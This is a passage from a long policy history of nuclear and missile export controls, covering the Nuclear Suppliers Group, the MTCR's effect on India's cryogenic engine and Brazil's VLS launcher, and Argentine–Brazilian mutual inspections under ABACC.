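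### Fourteen years without a meeting, and the 1992 rule

The full group met in September 1977 and then not again until March 1991. Stewart traces the gap mainly to France's refusal of full-scope safeguards and to the Carter administration's turn towards a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. The grievance of developing countries also played a part. British records show French officials arguing that another meeting would revive non-members' feeling that the suppliers were ganging up on them. The French officials also said they would not block a meeting if everyone else wanted one, so their fear of this complaint seems to have been a supporting reason, and perhaps a convenient one.

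The pause made it harder to control exports to Pakistan. Pakistan was building enrichment centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes, largely from ordinary industrial parts that were not on the trigger list. By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, which control the speed of electric motors and are also used in lifts. Without a working group of suppliers, British officials had to approach other governments one by one. In 1981 Britain proposed controls on centrifuge parts in the Zangger Committee instead, partly because developing countries were less likely to call a body rooted in the NPT a discriminatory club.

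The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War brought the suppliers back together. Iraq, an NPT member, had used dual-use goods to make equipment it could not openly import. France also changed its position and joined the treaty in 1992. In Warsaw that spring, the group adopted a dual-use list, the system of denial notices and, after seventeen years of argument, full-scope safeguards as a condition of significant new exports to non-nuclear-weapon states.

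This rule added no new obligation for NPT members, because they already accepted full inspection. It mainly affected the few states with nuclear programmes outside the treaty, chiefly India, Pakistan and Israel. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, it exempted contracts made on or before 3 April 1992 and allowed exceptional sales essential to the safe operation of existing plants. Congress had not exempted old contracts. But Tarapur lost this protection when the 1963 agreement expired in 1993. France stopped supplying fuel, and China, which was not yet in the group, took over in 1995. The group kept the full-scope rule for India until the waiver of 2008.

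### Did the suppliers rewrite Article IV?

Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement say that the suppliers changed the NPT's terms without the consent of the treaty's members. Article IV promises the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, and Article III makes safeguards the condition of supply. The London guidelines added "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can apply even to a state that has opened everything to inspectors. France helped write this condition while it was outside the treaty. Italy, itself a supplier, insisted in its 1978 letter accepting the guidelines that they could not limit its rights under Article IV.

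The suppliers reply that Article IV gives no state a right to any particular sale. They read Article III, which addresses "each State Party", as leaving every government to decide its own exports. In the group's latest account of itself, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), they add that few NPT members have ever been refused, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* calls the "cartel" charge unfair and points out that some governments belong to one supplier group while criticizing another.

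The suppliers are right about the treaty's text, but a right to peaceful technology loses much of its value if everyone able to sell it has agreed to restrict sales. The low number of refusals is also weaker evidence than the suppliers suggest, because a buyer who expects a refusal may never apply. The non-aligned complaint therefore has merit on enrichment and reprocessing. In 1990 a committee of the NPT's review conference asked the Zangger Committee to make sure that its rules did not hamper treaty members' peaceful programmes.

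The complaint is much weaker against full-scope safeguards. The same committee recommended them as a condition of supply two years before the suppliers adopted them. In 1995 the treaty's members, including most of the Non-Aligned Movement, endorsed the condition in a formal decision (reproduced in Zangger Committee, 2000). India had no vote because it had stayed out of the treaty, but it could hardly say that the suppliers had imposed this rule on the treaty from outside.

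### What denial did to India's programme

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 test, leaving India to finish a power station in Rajasthan that the two countries had been building together. The first reactor there, which Canada helped to complete, took about eight years from the start of construction to commercial service in 1973. The second took thirteen years and began service in 1981. India built its next reactor, near Madras, mostly with its own industry, which also took thirteen years.

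Export denials were one cause of delay in India's nuclear power program. Indian engineers were also learning to make large components for the first time, and the country's heavy-water plants ran late. Planners had aimed for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but India had about 2,700. Some of that shortfall would probably have occurred even with full access to foreign suppliers, because the target was ambitious and money was short. No reliable estimate separates the effect of denial from these other causes.

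Goswami, in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, describes a pattern in which the excluded country pays for more expensive alternatives and heavy domestic investment. If the substitutes work, it becomes permanently less dependent on its former suppliers. India's experience fits this pattern. It lost years of electricity generation but developed an industry that could design and build its own reactors. Goswami also treats nuclear controls as the most effective form of denial, leaving the target few ways around them. That is harder to reconcile with India, which kept Tarapur running with fuel from France and then China, and already had the reactor and skills it needed to produce plutonium.

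When the suppliers agreed on their guidelines, George Vest, who led the American side, warned Kissinger that the guidelines would not prevent "indigenous" development. India kept running CIRUS without safeguards, and in 1985 it started up Dhruva, a larger research reactor that it had built itself and did not have to open to inspectors.

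## The Missile Technology Control Regime and the space programmes of India and Brazil

The nuclear suppliers' guidelines covered the material for a bomb but not the rocket to deliver it. From 1983 seven industrial powers (Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) negotiated in secret to fill that gap, and on 16 April 1987 they announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). By then India had put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket, and Brazil was trying to. Both wanted foreign parts and know-how for their launchers, but the governments best able to supply these had just agreed to restrict their export.

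The MTCR's founders could not appeal to consent as defenders of the NPT do, because India and Brazil had never agreed to forgo rockets. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) points out that treaties prohibit or limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but no such treaty covers missiles.

### What the members agreed to restrict

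The regime's control list has two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, along with their stages, engines and guidance sets and the plants that make them. The founders based the range on the Soviet Scud missile, which experts then thought marked the technological threshold for delivering a nuclear warhead (Alberque and Wright, 2021, *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*). Category II covers less capable systems and a long list of dual-use goods such as propellants, test equipment and navigation instruments. Members have more latitude to export these.

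Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, members apply "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports "regardless of their purpose". They may make rare exceptions, but only if the buyer's government first gives binding assurances and the seller's government takes responsibility for keeping the item to its stated use. Members will not export factories that produce Category I items at all "until further notice".

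The guidelines contain no penalties, but in November 1990 the United States amended its own law to require sanctions on foreign organisations that traded in breach of them. The law could apply to an organisation even if its government had never joined the regime.

The regime's guidelines "are not designed to impede national space programs", but only as long as those programmes "could not contribute" to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Almost any rocket that can reach orbit could contribute, so this condition removes most of the assurance.

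The guidelines also leave out manned aircraft, although a fighter-bomber can carry a nuclear weapon much further than 300 km. China, which exported missiles, at first called the regime discriminatory because Western governments restricted missiles but went on selling the advanced aircraft that missiles competed with.

### Why a satellite launcher resembles a missile

A rocket's range depends mainly on how fast it is going when its engines stop. Ignoring air resistance, a missile needs about 1.7 km per second to travel 300 km, 5.9 km per second for 5,000 km and 7.2 km per second for 10,000 km. A satellite in low orbit needs about 7.8 km per second, so a country that can launch one has solved most of the problem of reaching another continent with a missile.

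| | Satellite launcher | Long-range ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | Drops empty stages to reach about 7.8 km per second | Drops empty stages to reach about 7 km per second |
| Guidance | Must stop the engines at the right speed and angle to reach the planned orbit | Must do the same to hit the target |
| Payload | A satellite that stays in space | A warhead with a heat shield to survive re-entry |
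| Readiness | Can spend days on the launch pad | Should be ready to fire at short notice |

India's space and missile programmes did overlap. The first stage of its Agni missile, tested in 1989, came from the rocket that had launched its first satellite. The Wisconsin Project's *India's Missiles* describes West German help with guidance, rocket testing and composite materials in the 1970s and 1980s that was nominally for the space programme but equally useful for missiles.

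The comparison between space launchers and missiles is weakest for cryogenic engines, which no country has used in a fielded missile. These engines burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives more thrust per kilogram of propellant than other fuels. But ISRO's *Indigenous Cryogenic Engine and Stage* notes that hydrogen liquefies at −253 °C and oxygen at −183 °C, and describes the complex ground equipment needed to store and load them. Because the propellants boil away, crews cannot keep a rocket fuelled and waiting. The Indian news site The Wire argues that the military concern is baseless because fuelling such an engine and loading it onto a rocket takes days.

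American officials were more concerned about the know-how that would come with the sale than about the engines. The Indian magazine *Frontline*, citing a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says they feared military uses of this technology, such as the integration of rocket stages. Henry Sokolski, a Washington non-proliferation specialist, claimed in *Space Technology Transfers and Missile Proliferation* that the Russian upper stage could extend the range of Indian rockets to Beijing and improve their accuracy. The concern about know-how was reasonable, but India was already acquiring these skills from its other rockets.

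### India's contract with Glavkosmos

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted to launch its own communications satellites, which weighed about two tonnes and had to reach an orbit 36,000 km up. The simplest way was to replace the top two stages of an existing rocket with a single cryogenic stage. ISRO estimated in the late 1980s that it would need about 15 years to develop one alone and about six if it bought the technology.

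According to Frontline, Japan refused to sell India an engine, and talks over an American one failed. France offered its engine for 10 billion rupees, with restrictions on commercial launches, but India's finance ministry rejected the price. Japan, the United States and France were all founders of the missile regime. France's offer suggests that at least one founder did not consider the technology too dangerous to sell to India if the price was right, though Frontline does not give a precise date for the offer.

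In January 1991 ISRO signed a contract worth 2.35 billion rupees (about $128 million) with Glavkosmos, the Soviet commercial space agency, for two flight-ready stages, an option on three more, and the technology to make them in India. US officials later valued the deal at $350 million.

The engine was far over the regime's limit. Category I begins at a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of 1.1 million newton-seconds. ISRO's later copy of the engine produces 73,550 newtons for 720 seconds, or about 53 million newton-seconds, 48 times the limit. The limit applies however long an engine takes to fuel. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) quotes S. Chandrashekhar, who worked at ISRO's headquarters, recalling that he told colleagues sanctions were inevitable and the failing Soviet Union would not withstand American pressure, but nobody would listen.

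On 11 May 1992 the United States banned ISRO and Glavkosmos for two years from American licensed exports, imports and government contracts. The US State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) called the regime's guidelines "the international standard for such matters". Neither India nor Russia belonged to the group that had written them, so the charge of exclusion from rule-making fully applies here.

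Russia gave way in July 1993. The American terms, which the two governments settled in detail that autumn, included $400 million of space-station work over four years and permission to launch satellites for Western customers. Yuri Koptev, the head of Russia's space agency, told a parliamentary hearing that good relations with Washington would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India. He added that cancelling would remove a potential competitor in the launch market, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). Indians had long suspected such a motive, but Koptev's remark is evidence of Moscow's reasoning, not Washington's.

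Under the revised contract, Russia would supply engines but not the technology to make them. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993) cites a US official as saying that the engines alone might be worth only $2 million or $3 million each, so almost all the value had been in the technology. India eventually received seven flight-ready stages.

To lift the sanctions, the United States required India to stop importing the production technology, promise to use the Russian stages only for satellites, and commit to export controls consistent with the missile regime. In a March 1994 answer printed in the Rajya Sabha's *US Pre-conditions on ISRO* (1994), the Indian government said that the original contract already contained assurances about civilian use. It promised "self-restraint" in exports but had reservations about the regime's "adhoc and discriminatory"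 controls.

### How long the denial delayed India

ISRO began again in April 1994, working from the Russian design. A minister told parliament that an Indian stage would be ready for testing by the end of 1998. Engineers first fired an Indian-built engine on the ground in February 2000. The stage failed on its first flight in April 2010 and first flew successfully on 5 January 2014.

If imported technology had taken the six years that ISRO expected, an Indian stage would have been ready in about 1997, so the delay was roughly 17 years. ISRO estimated that developing the stage alone would take nine years longer than importing the technology, and another three years passed between signing the Russian contract and starting afresh. The other five are the project's overrun on ISRO's 15-year estimate. On these rough figures, the denial accounts for about 12 of the 17 years. That is probably too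 high, because ISRO wanted to import when it made the six-year estimate and was usually optimistic. In 1993 its chairman was promising an Indian stage in four years while his engineers privately said ten.

ISRO had also wasted time before any supplier refused it technology. In the mid-1970s a French company offered it cryogenic technology for ten million rupees, a thousandth of the later price, but ISRO declined because it wanted to concentrate on another engine. In 1983 a study team produced a 15-volume plan for developing a cryogenic engine in India. According to The Hindu, ISRO then spent years "dithering" over whether to buy or build. If it had started at once and taken the 15 years it estimated, it would have finished around 1998 and would not have needed the Russian contract.

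Russian technology was difficult to copy even with help. Indian officials claimed that Glavkosmos had handed over more than four-fifths of the production technology before the revised terms took effect, and Sokolski cites a minister's statement that Russia had sent drawings of the engine in September 1993. If these accounts are true, the sanctions stopped much less than either side admitted at the time. ISRO still had to learn to join the thrust chamber's parts by vacuum brazing, and it had to build a turbopump that worked with hot gas at one end and liquid hydrogen at the other.

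The rest of the rocket caused delays too. The first launch of the whole vehicle, planned for 1995–96, took place in April 2001 with a Russian stage that performed below expectations. By Frontline's count, only two of the six flights with Russian stages succeeded. The Russian stage caused two of the failures, and India's own booster motors caused the other two. In a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the government blamed the later delays on failures with both Russian and Indian stages.

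The denial hardly affected the weapon it was supposed to prevent. In April 2012 India tested the Agni-V, a solid-fuelled missile with a range of about 5,000 km, enough to reach Beijing. India's civilian cryogenic stage did not fly successfully until almost two years later. In the meantime India paid foreign companies to launch most of its large communications satellites, so the denial mainly increased its spending and reduced its independence, rather than depriving it of television or telephone services.

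### Brazil's launcher

Brazil's VLS was a four-stage solid-fuel rocket, about 50 tonnes at launch, designed to put small satellites into low orbit from Alcântara on the country's northern coast. Planners had hoped to fly it in 1989. It could have carried a 500 kg warhead far beyond 300 km, so its major parts fell into Category I. Washington was also suspicious because Brazilian firms had tried in the 1980s to develop ballistic missiles from research rockets, and because around 1990 a retired air force officer who had led Brazil's rocket work took a team of engineers to Iraq to work on missiles. Western governments held up sales of guidance equipment and motor materials, and Brazil turned to Russia for some of them.

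Brazil joined the missile regime in October 1995 on better terms than some other states. It had set up a civilian space agency in 1994 and passed an export control law in the month it joined, and it kept its VLS launcher. South Africa, which joined the same year, had given up its launcher, and Argentina, a member since 1993, had abandoned its Condor II missile. The regime had no published rule explaining the difference, so a state considering an application could reasonably wonder which treatment it would get.

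The VLS first flew in November 1997. One of its four first-stage motors did not ignite, and controllers destroyed the rocket about a minute after launch. In December 1999 the next rocket failed when its second stage malfunctioned. On 22 August 2003, three days before the planned third launch, a motor ignited while technicians were working on the rocket at the pad, and 21 people died. The official inquiry found that an electrical fault had set off the motor, and criticised low funding and poor management of the programme. Brazil formally abandoned the VLS in 2016 without another attempt at orbit.

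Many Brazilians blame foreign denial of technology for the programme's end, and there is evidence to support them. Brazil lost time in the 1980s and early 1990s looking for parts it could not buy, and joining the regime did not end American resistance. In 2009, Ukraine was planning to launch its own rockets from Alcântara. According to a diplomatic cable later released by WikiLeaks, the United States told Ukraine that year that it did not want launcher technology passed to Brazil. An accident inquiry would also not count sales that suppliers never attempted.

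Denial probably explains a good part of Brazil's wait until 1997, but money and management better explain what happened afterwards. All three failures came after Brazil had joined the regime, and they involved motors and ignition systems that Brazil had designed and built itself. The years when Western governments were holding up parts were also years of debt crisis and very high inflation, which would have slowed any expensive programme. India faced a formal embargo and lost a signed contract, yet it built a much more difficult engine. It also spent far more on its space programme than Brazil did, tried again after each failure and kept its engineers.

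### The dispute over Alcântara

Alcântara lies about two degrees south of the equator, where the Earth's rotation gives a rocket heading east the most help. Brazil hoped to rent the site to foreign companies. Most commercial satellites contain American parts, and the United States will not let them go to a foreign launch site without a technology safeguards agreement, which sets out who may enter the areas where crews handle the equipment. (These safeguards have nothing to do with the IAEA's.)

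The two governments signed such an agreement in April 2000. It reserved areas of the base for people authorised by the United States and limited Brazil's right to inspect incoming containers. It also barred Brazil from spending its launch fees on developing rockets. Members of Brazil's Congress objected that the agreement would give a foreign power control over Brazilian territory. The fee clause was especially hard to defend because, unlike the access restrictions, it protected no technology and could only slow down the VLS. President Lula's government withdrew the agreement from Congress in 2003.

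Brazil replaced the American business with a Ukrainian partnership, which it ended in 2015 without a launch. In March 2019 President Bolsonaro's government signed a new agreement with the United States, and Brazil's Congress approved it that November. The new text let Brazil spend launch fees on its space programme, though not on Category I systems. That limit still covered a launcher like the VLS, which by then no longer existed. Brazil had held out over the terms for almost twenty years and got a modest improvement, while Alcântara earned almost nothing from commercial launches.

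### India joins the regime it had called discriminatory

In 1994 India refused to commit itself to the missile regime's guidelines. In 2005 it promised to follow them as part of its nuclear agreement with the United States, and in June 2015 it applied to join. The members decide by consensus, and Italy blocked the application for a time over an unrelated dispute, India's arrest of two Italian servicemen. India became a member on 27 June 2016, three days after its bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group stalled in Seoul. China had opposed that bid but could not veto India's entry to the missile regime because it is not a member.

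In 1994 India had complained about controls that others wrote and applied to it. Membership gave it a vote on the guidelines without requiring any change to their text. The guidelines give members no preferential treatment, so officially India gained no trading advantage, but in practice membership helps. Sokolski explains that the 1990 US law prohibited sanctions on an exporter whose customer was another member. India and Russia had also kept the advertised range of their joint cruise missile, BrahMos, at 290 km, just under the threshold, and within months of India's accession they agreed to extend it.

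Business Today's *Game-changer for ISRO* (December 2025) reported that Russia had agreed to transfer to India all the technology for a large kerosene and liquid-oxygen engine. If the report is right, India will receive the kind of transfer that the United States stopped in 1993, this time from a fellow MTCR member. The regime's ban on exporting Category I production facilities also applies to exports between members.

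### Washington reinterprets the rules

The threshold that covered India's engine later hindered American exporters. Large surveillance and attack drones can carry 500 kg for 300 km, so they fell into Category I. China, which did not belong to the regime, was also selling drones. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* called the rules "gravely out of date" for many drones. The United States proposed easing them for drones that fly slower than 800 km per hour. When other members would not agree, it adopted the change on its own in 2020.

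On 3 January 2025 President Biden issued a memorandum that loosened the American interpretation of the presumption of denial. Crowell & Moring's *Biden Administration Updates Policy Guidance* (2025) explains that it told agencies to be more flexible in reviewing Category I missiles, drones and space launch vehicles for "certain partners with strong export control systems". The memorandum kept the ban on complete production facilities and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*, repeated the clause on national space programmes. In September 2025 news reports said that the Trump administration planned to treat large drones as aircraft rather than missiles, which would open the way to sales to Saudi Arabia.

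The memorandum addressed the old grievance about American reviews of space exports to fellow members, but it gave new grounds for the charge that the United States makes exceptions selectively. American officials decide who meets the criterion of "strong export control systems". In 1992 the United States told India that the guidelines were an international standard. By 2025 it was adjusting that standard without the other members' consent, to the benefit of its friends.

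### Has the regime worked?

Alberque and Wright credit the regime with helping to slow or stop several missile programmes, including those of Libya, India and South Korea, and Condor II, which Argentina had pursued with Egypt and Iraq. They also think that a determined state will probably get advanced missiles anyway. Three states had cruise missiles in 1987, and by 2021, 23 states and one armed group did. This growth doesn't prove that the regime failed, since without controls more states might have acquired them, and sooner. But the regime's best successes came alongside other pressures, such as debt, American diplomacy or the wish to join NATO, so its own effect is hard to isolate. In India's case, the Agni-V suggests that the regime slowed a satellite launcher more than a missile.

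Critics call the regime a cartel. Alberque and Wright, who support missile controls, also describe it as "innately" discriminatory in effect, because members trade among themselves and seek exemptions for their friends. The regime does not limit members' existing missiles, such as the Trident submarine missile that the United States and Britain both operate.

The complaint lost some force after 2004, when UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to have effective export controls. Brockmann and colleagues say this eased controversy over the regime, since a poor country drafting its first export law could use the regime's public list. But the resolution did not settle who writes the list. Members rejected China's 2004 application over doubts about its export controls, and India has been the only notable new member since. In 2014 the regime created a formal procedure for outsiders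 to adopt its guidelines without becoming members. Adherents take on the obligations but get no vote, and only Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia have used the procedure.

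## Argentina and Brazil inspect each other, from 1980

Argentina and Brazil considered the NPT discriminatory and stayed outside it until the 1990s. Each was building plants that could have served a weapons programme, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. By March 1994 they had opened all their nuclear material to inspection by each other and by the IAEA, although neither had yet joined the treaty.

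### Two programmes outside inspection

In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy eight power reactors from West Germany, together with plants to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, all under safeguards. American pressure left Brazil with an untested enrichment method, which it later abandoned, and the Carter administration cancelled its guarantee of fuel for Brazil's first power reactor. According to Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra's *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018), the loss of that guarantee revived demands for an independent programme. The armed forces then began three secret projects outside any safeguards agreement. The army planned a graphite reactor that could make plutonium, the air force tried to enrich uranium with lasers, and the navy built centrifuges, the only one of the three projects to succeed.

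Argentina, also under military rule, was building its own enrichment and reprocessing plants and had produced plutonium in a laboratory. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge attribute the two programmes partly to a desire for energy for industry and partly to rivalry in the River Plate basin, where each country doubted that the other's work was peaceful.

A secret 1984 paper from Brazil's National Security Council listed producing nuclear explosives for "peaceful purposes" among the programme's aims. Two years earlier, Brazilian intelligence officers in Buenos Aires had reported that Argentina was not building a bomb at the time. Goldemberg and his co-authors found no historical evidence that either state had a weapons programme, only secret work on technologies that would have made one easier. Goldemberg served in the Brazilian government that ended most of this work, so he is not a neutral witness,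 but he and his co-authors acknowledge the 1984 paper and the secrecy.

### From presidential visits to an inspectorate

The military governments of Argentina and Brazil settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in May 1980 that provided for joint work but no inspections. In November 1985 their civilian successors, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy at the border. Sarney toured the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant in Patagonia, which Argentina had built in secret, in 1987, and Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's centrifuge site at Iperó the following year. ABACC's list of agreements includes a joint declaration after each visit.

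The presidents' visits committed each government to acknowledging its most sensitive plant to its rival, and gave scientists and diplomats on both sides a reason to keep meeting. The visits did not verify anything, because a president touring a plant cannot tell whether uranium is missing.

The next presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, turned the visits into a system of inspection. In 1990 Collor symbolically closed a shaft at an air force site in the state of Pará that the press had described as a nuclear test site. That November he and Menem met at Foz do Iguaçu and announced a common system to account for nuclear material. Nuclear Engineering International dates the start of reciprocal inspections to this declaration, which also opened talks with the IAEA.

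On 18 July 1991 the foreign ministers of Argentina and Brazil signed a treaty in Guadalajara, Mexico, that confined nuclear energy to peaceful uses. Brazil gave up its claim to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which it had defended in the 1960s. The treaty created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. In December the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement (IAEA document INFCIRC/435), which came into force in March 1994.

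### How an inspection works

The accounting starts with the plant operator. If a Brazilian fuel factory begins the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 40 tonnes and ships 35, its books should show 105 tonnes at the end. The operator then measures what is there, and any difference is called "material unaccounted for". A small difference is normal, because measurements have errors and some material sticks in pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether the difference is too large to explain this way, and whether the operator's figures are true.

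Plant operators report through their national authorities to ABACC, which keeps central accounts for both countries and sends the IAEA a monthly report of changes. ABACC's secretariat calls up inspectors for each visit, sending Argentines to Brazilian plants and Brazilians to Argentine ones. The inspectors are not full-time staff, and most work in their own country's nuclear industry. Their government nominates them, but during a mission they answer only to ABACC's secretary.

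At the factory, inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports, count containers, measure the uranium with portable instruments and take samples for a laboratory. They also check cameras and seals, which show whether anyone has moved material since the last visit.

IAEA inspectors normally work alongside ABACC's. The four-party agreement, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), requires the two agencies to avoid unnecessary duplication. They draw samples together from the same randomly chosen items, and ABACC gives the IAEA its inspection reports. The IAEA must still make its own measurements and reach its own conclusions. It can also carry out some routine inspections without notice. If it cannot verify that material has stayed out of weapons, its board can report this to the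 UN Security Council.

Enrichment plants are the hardest to inspect, because inspectors need to know that the plant is not making undeclared material, while the operator wants to hide how its centrifuges work. The agreement lets a state show the IAEA sensitive design documents on its own premises instead of handing them over. The two agencies can also check a secret stage of the process by measuring only what goes in and what comes out.

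ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives these figures for the year:

| | In Argentina | In Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 |
| Checks of a plant's full inventory | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

Brazil's inspector-days were unusually high because ABACC had inspectors almost continuously at the Angra 2 power station from April to September, while its operators moved spent fuel to dry storage. The total of 543 inspector-days is about a year of full-time work for two or three people. ABACC had 100 inspectors, 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine, and used 55 of them. A commission with two members from each country supervises the secretariat, which has six from each. In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections, seven more than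 the year before, with 98 inspectors.

### Which complaints the design answers

The design best answers the charge of exclusion from rule-making, because Argentina and Brazil wrote the common system themselves. In a 2016 article published by the Brazilian government, their foreign ministers recalled that the four-party talks were the first in which the two countries had faced an international body as a joint delegation. Their freedom was limited, since the resulting agreement closely follows the IAEA's standard agreement for non-nuclear members of the NPT. But they did win a promise that the IAEA would treat ABACC no less favourably than comparable regional inspectorates, and a separate procedure for submarine fuel, which Brazil wanted for its navy.

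The agreement only partly answers the objection to unequal status. It gives Argentina and Brazil identical duties, and neither had to endorse a treaty that recognised five other states as nuclear powers. But it put no obligation on those five, and Argentina and Brazil ended up renouncing the same things as the NPT's lower tier.

The burden of inspection did not shrink. Brazil told the NPT's members in 2015 that all its nuclear material was "doubly verified" (United Nations, 2015). A Brazilian plant manager receives two sets of inspectors, while a manager in an ordinary NPT member outside Europe receives one, and the five nuclear powers still accept inspections only voluntarily. But Argentina and Brazil gained reciprocity, since each inspects the other's plants, and this makes the burden easier to defend at home.

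The agreement removed one obstacle to peaceful nuclear use by letting Argentina and Brazil meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's demand for full-scope safeguards without joining the NPT. Exporters could still refuse to sell them enrichment technology. The agreement does not address the charge of selective exception, because a bilateral arrangement does not affect how Washington treats India or Israel.

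Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998, both as non-nuclear-weapon states. In Argentina's case, the existing inspections carried over under an exchange of letters reproduced in the IAEA's *Accord du 13 décembre 1991 entre la République argentine* (1997). NPT membership made the inspections somewhat more secure. The four-party agreement lasts only while both countries remain parties to the Guadalajara treaty, so either could have ended IAEA inspection in both by leaving that treaty. As NPT members, they have a separate obligation to accept safeguards.

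### Could the partners cover for each other?

Two governments that trust each other may not inspect each other rigorously. ABACC's inspectors come from the industries they inspect, and each knows that colleagues from the other country will soon visit plants like their own. ABACC's commission has two members from each country, so it would also find it difficult to act against either. ABACC concluded in 2024 that both countries had kept their commitments, but a lax inspectorate would have reported the same thing.

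The IAEA's presence is the main safeguard against collusion between a plant's operator and ABACC inspectors. To hide a diversion at a declared plant, they would also have to deceive IAEA inspectors, who take part of the same samples. The agreement lets the IAEA consider how effective ABACC's work is when deciding how much to inspect, so it can rely on ABACC less if the two agencies' results do not match.

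This protection is weaker against undeclared plants. In routine inspections the IAEA may go only to agreed points in declared facilities, and to get wider access it must first consult the state and ABACC. A neighbour's intelligence service might notice a hidden plant, and a neighbour has more to fear from one than officials in Vienna do. This is a reason to expect Argentina to watch Brazil closely, as long as the two countries remain slightly suspicious of each other.

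If the IAEA checks everything anyway, ABACC's technical contribution is modest. It keeps the nuclear material accounts, supplies inspectors who know the industry and owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. Its political contribution is larger, because each government's own nationals inspect the other's plants, so neither government has to rely on the IAEA's assurances.

### Why it worked there

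Argentina and Brazil accepted inspectors when Presidents Menem and Collor wanted better relations with richer countries. The usual explanation is the return to civilian rule, which did make the nuclear programmes easier to expose and harder to justify. Brazil's 1988 constitution limited nuclear activities to peaceful purposes and required Congress to approve them, which the secret military projects had never needed. But generals had signed the 1980 agreement, and the two countries' first civilian presidents were in office together for years without setting up inspections.

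Export controls also contributed to that decision. The United States suspected Brazil of a weapons programme and blocked sales of high-speed computers to its state oil company, its space institute and its universities. Denying Brazil technology had helped push its military into unsafeguarded nuclear work in the late 1970s, but a decade later it gave a civilian government a reason to prove that the work was over. Goldemberg and his colleagues similarly argue that denial cannot stop a determined state but can slow it until its politics change.

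The two countries also had less to give up than most rivals. Neither had a bomb or faced a neighbour with one, though Argentina had fought Britain, a nuclear power, over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Their nuclear abilities were similar, so mutual inspections would reveal about as much about one as about the other. Trade between them helped to hold the arrangement together, but it can hardly have caused it, since most of the growth came after the agreement, when trade rose sevenfold in five years.

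### Attempts elsewhere

North and South Korea tried something similar at almost the same time, renouncing nuclear weapons in January 1992 and agreeing to inspect each other through a joint commission. The South wanted short-notice inspections of sites it suspected, including military ones, but the North refused, and the commission never carried out an inspection. Argentina and Brazil had spent five years on visits and declarations before they negotiated access, while the Koreas began with access, the hardest question, and were still formally at war.

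Supporters of a Middle Eastern zone free of nuclear weapons have also pointed to ABACC as a model for a regional inspectorate. Israel has an unacknowledged nuclear arsenal, which it regards as a guarantee of survival among hostile neighbours, several of which do not recognise it. Reciprocal inspection would require Israel to disclose and probably surrender its weapons, while its neighbours would mostly be opening civilian plants.

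Pakistan proposed mutual inspections to India in 1979, before ABACC existed, but India refused. Its main reason was that the agreement would have left China free to build weapons, and China had also been central to India's objections to the NPT. India also had grounds to doubt the offer, because Pakistan was already pursuing enrichment in secret. After both countries tested weapons in 1998, a system like ABACC's no longer suited them, because its purpose is to confirm that no nuclear material goes into bombs.

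## India's 1998 tests and the charge of nuclear apartheid

For more than twenty years after its 1974 explosion, India neither declared itself a nuclear power nor gave up the means of becoming one, a policy officials called keeping the "nuclear option" open. India's weapons work was further advanced than they admitted. *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence* (Kampani, 1998) uses details that came out after the 1998 tests to date the order to build usable weapons to 1988, under Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi, and a small secret arsenal to 1990. In a speech at the UN in June 1988, Gandhi also asked the nuclear powers to eliminate their weapons by 2010.

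In 1995 and 1996 other governments took two decisions that made this middle position harder to keep.

### The treaty becomes permanent

The NPT's original term of 25 years ran out in 1995. Its members met in New York that spring to decide whether to extend it indefinitely, for one fixed period, or for a series of fixed periods. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states wanted a series, so that the nuclear powers would have to keep earning renewal. The United States and its allies wanted an indefinite extension and had secured a majority for it. South Africa, a year after the end of apartheid, backed an indefinite extension but proposed that the nuclear powers make commitments in return.

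On 11 May 1995 the conference adopted a package without a vote. It extended the treaty indefinitely, strengthened the five-yearly reviews and listed disarmament goals, the first being a complete ban on nuclear testing by 1996. India had no say because it had not joined the treaty.

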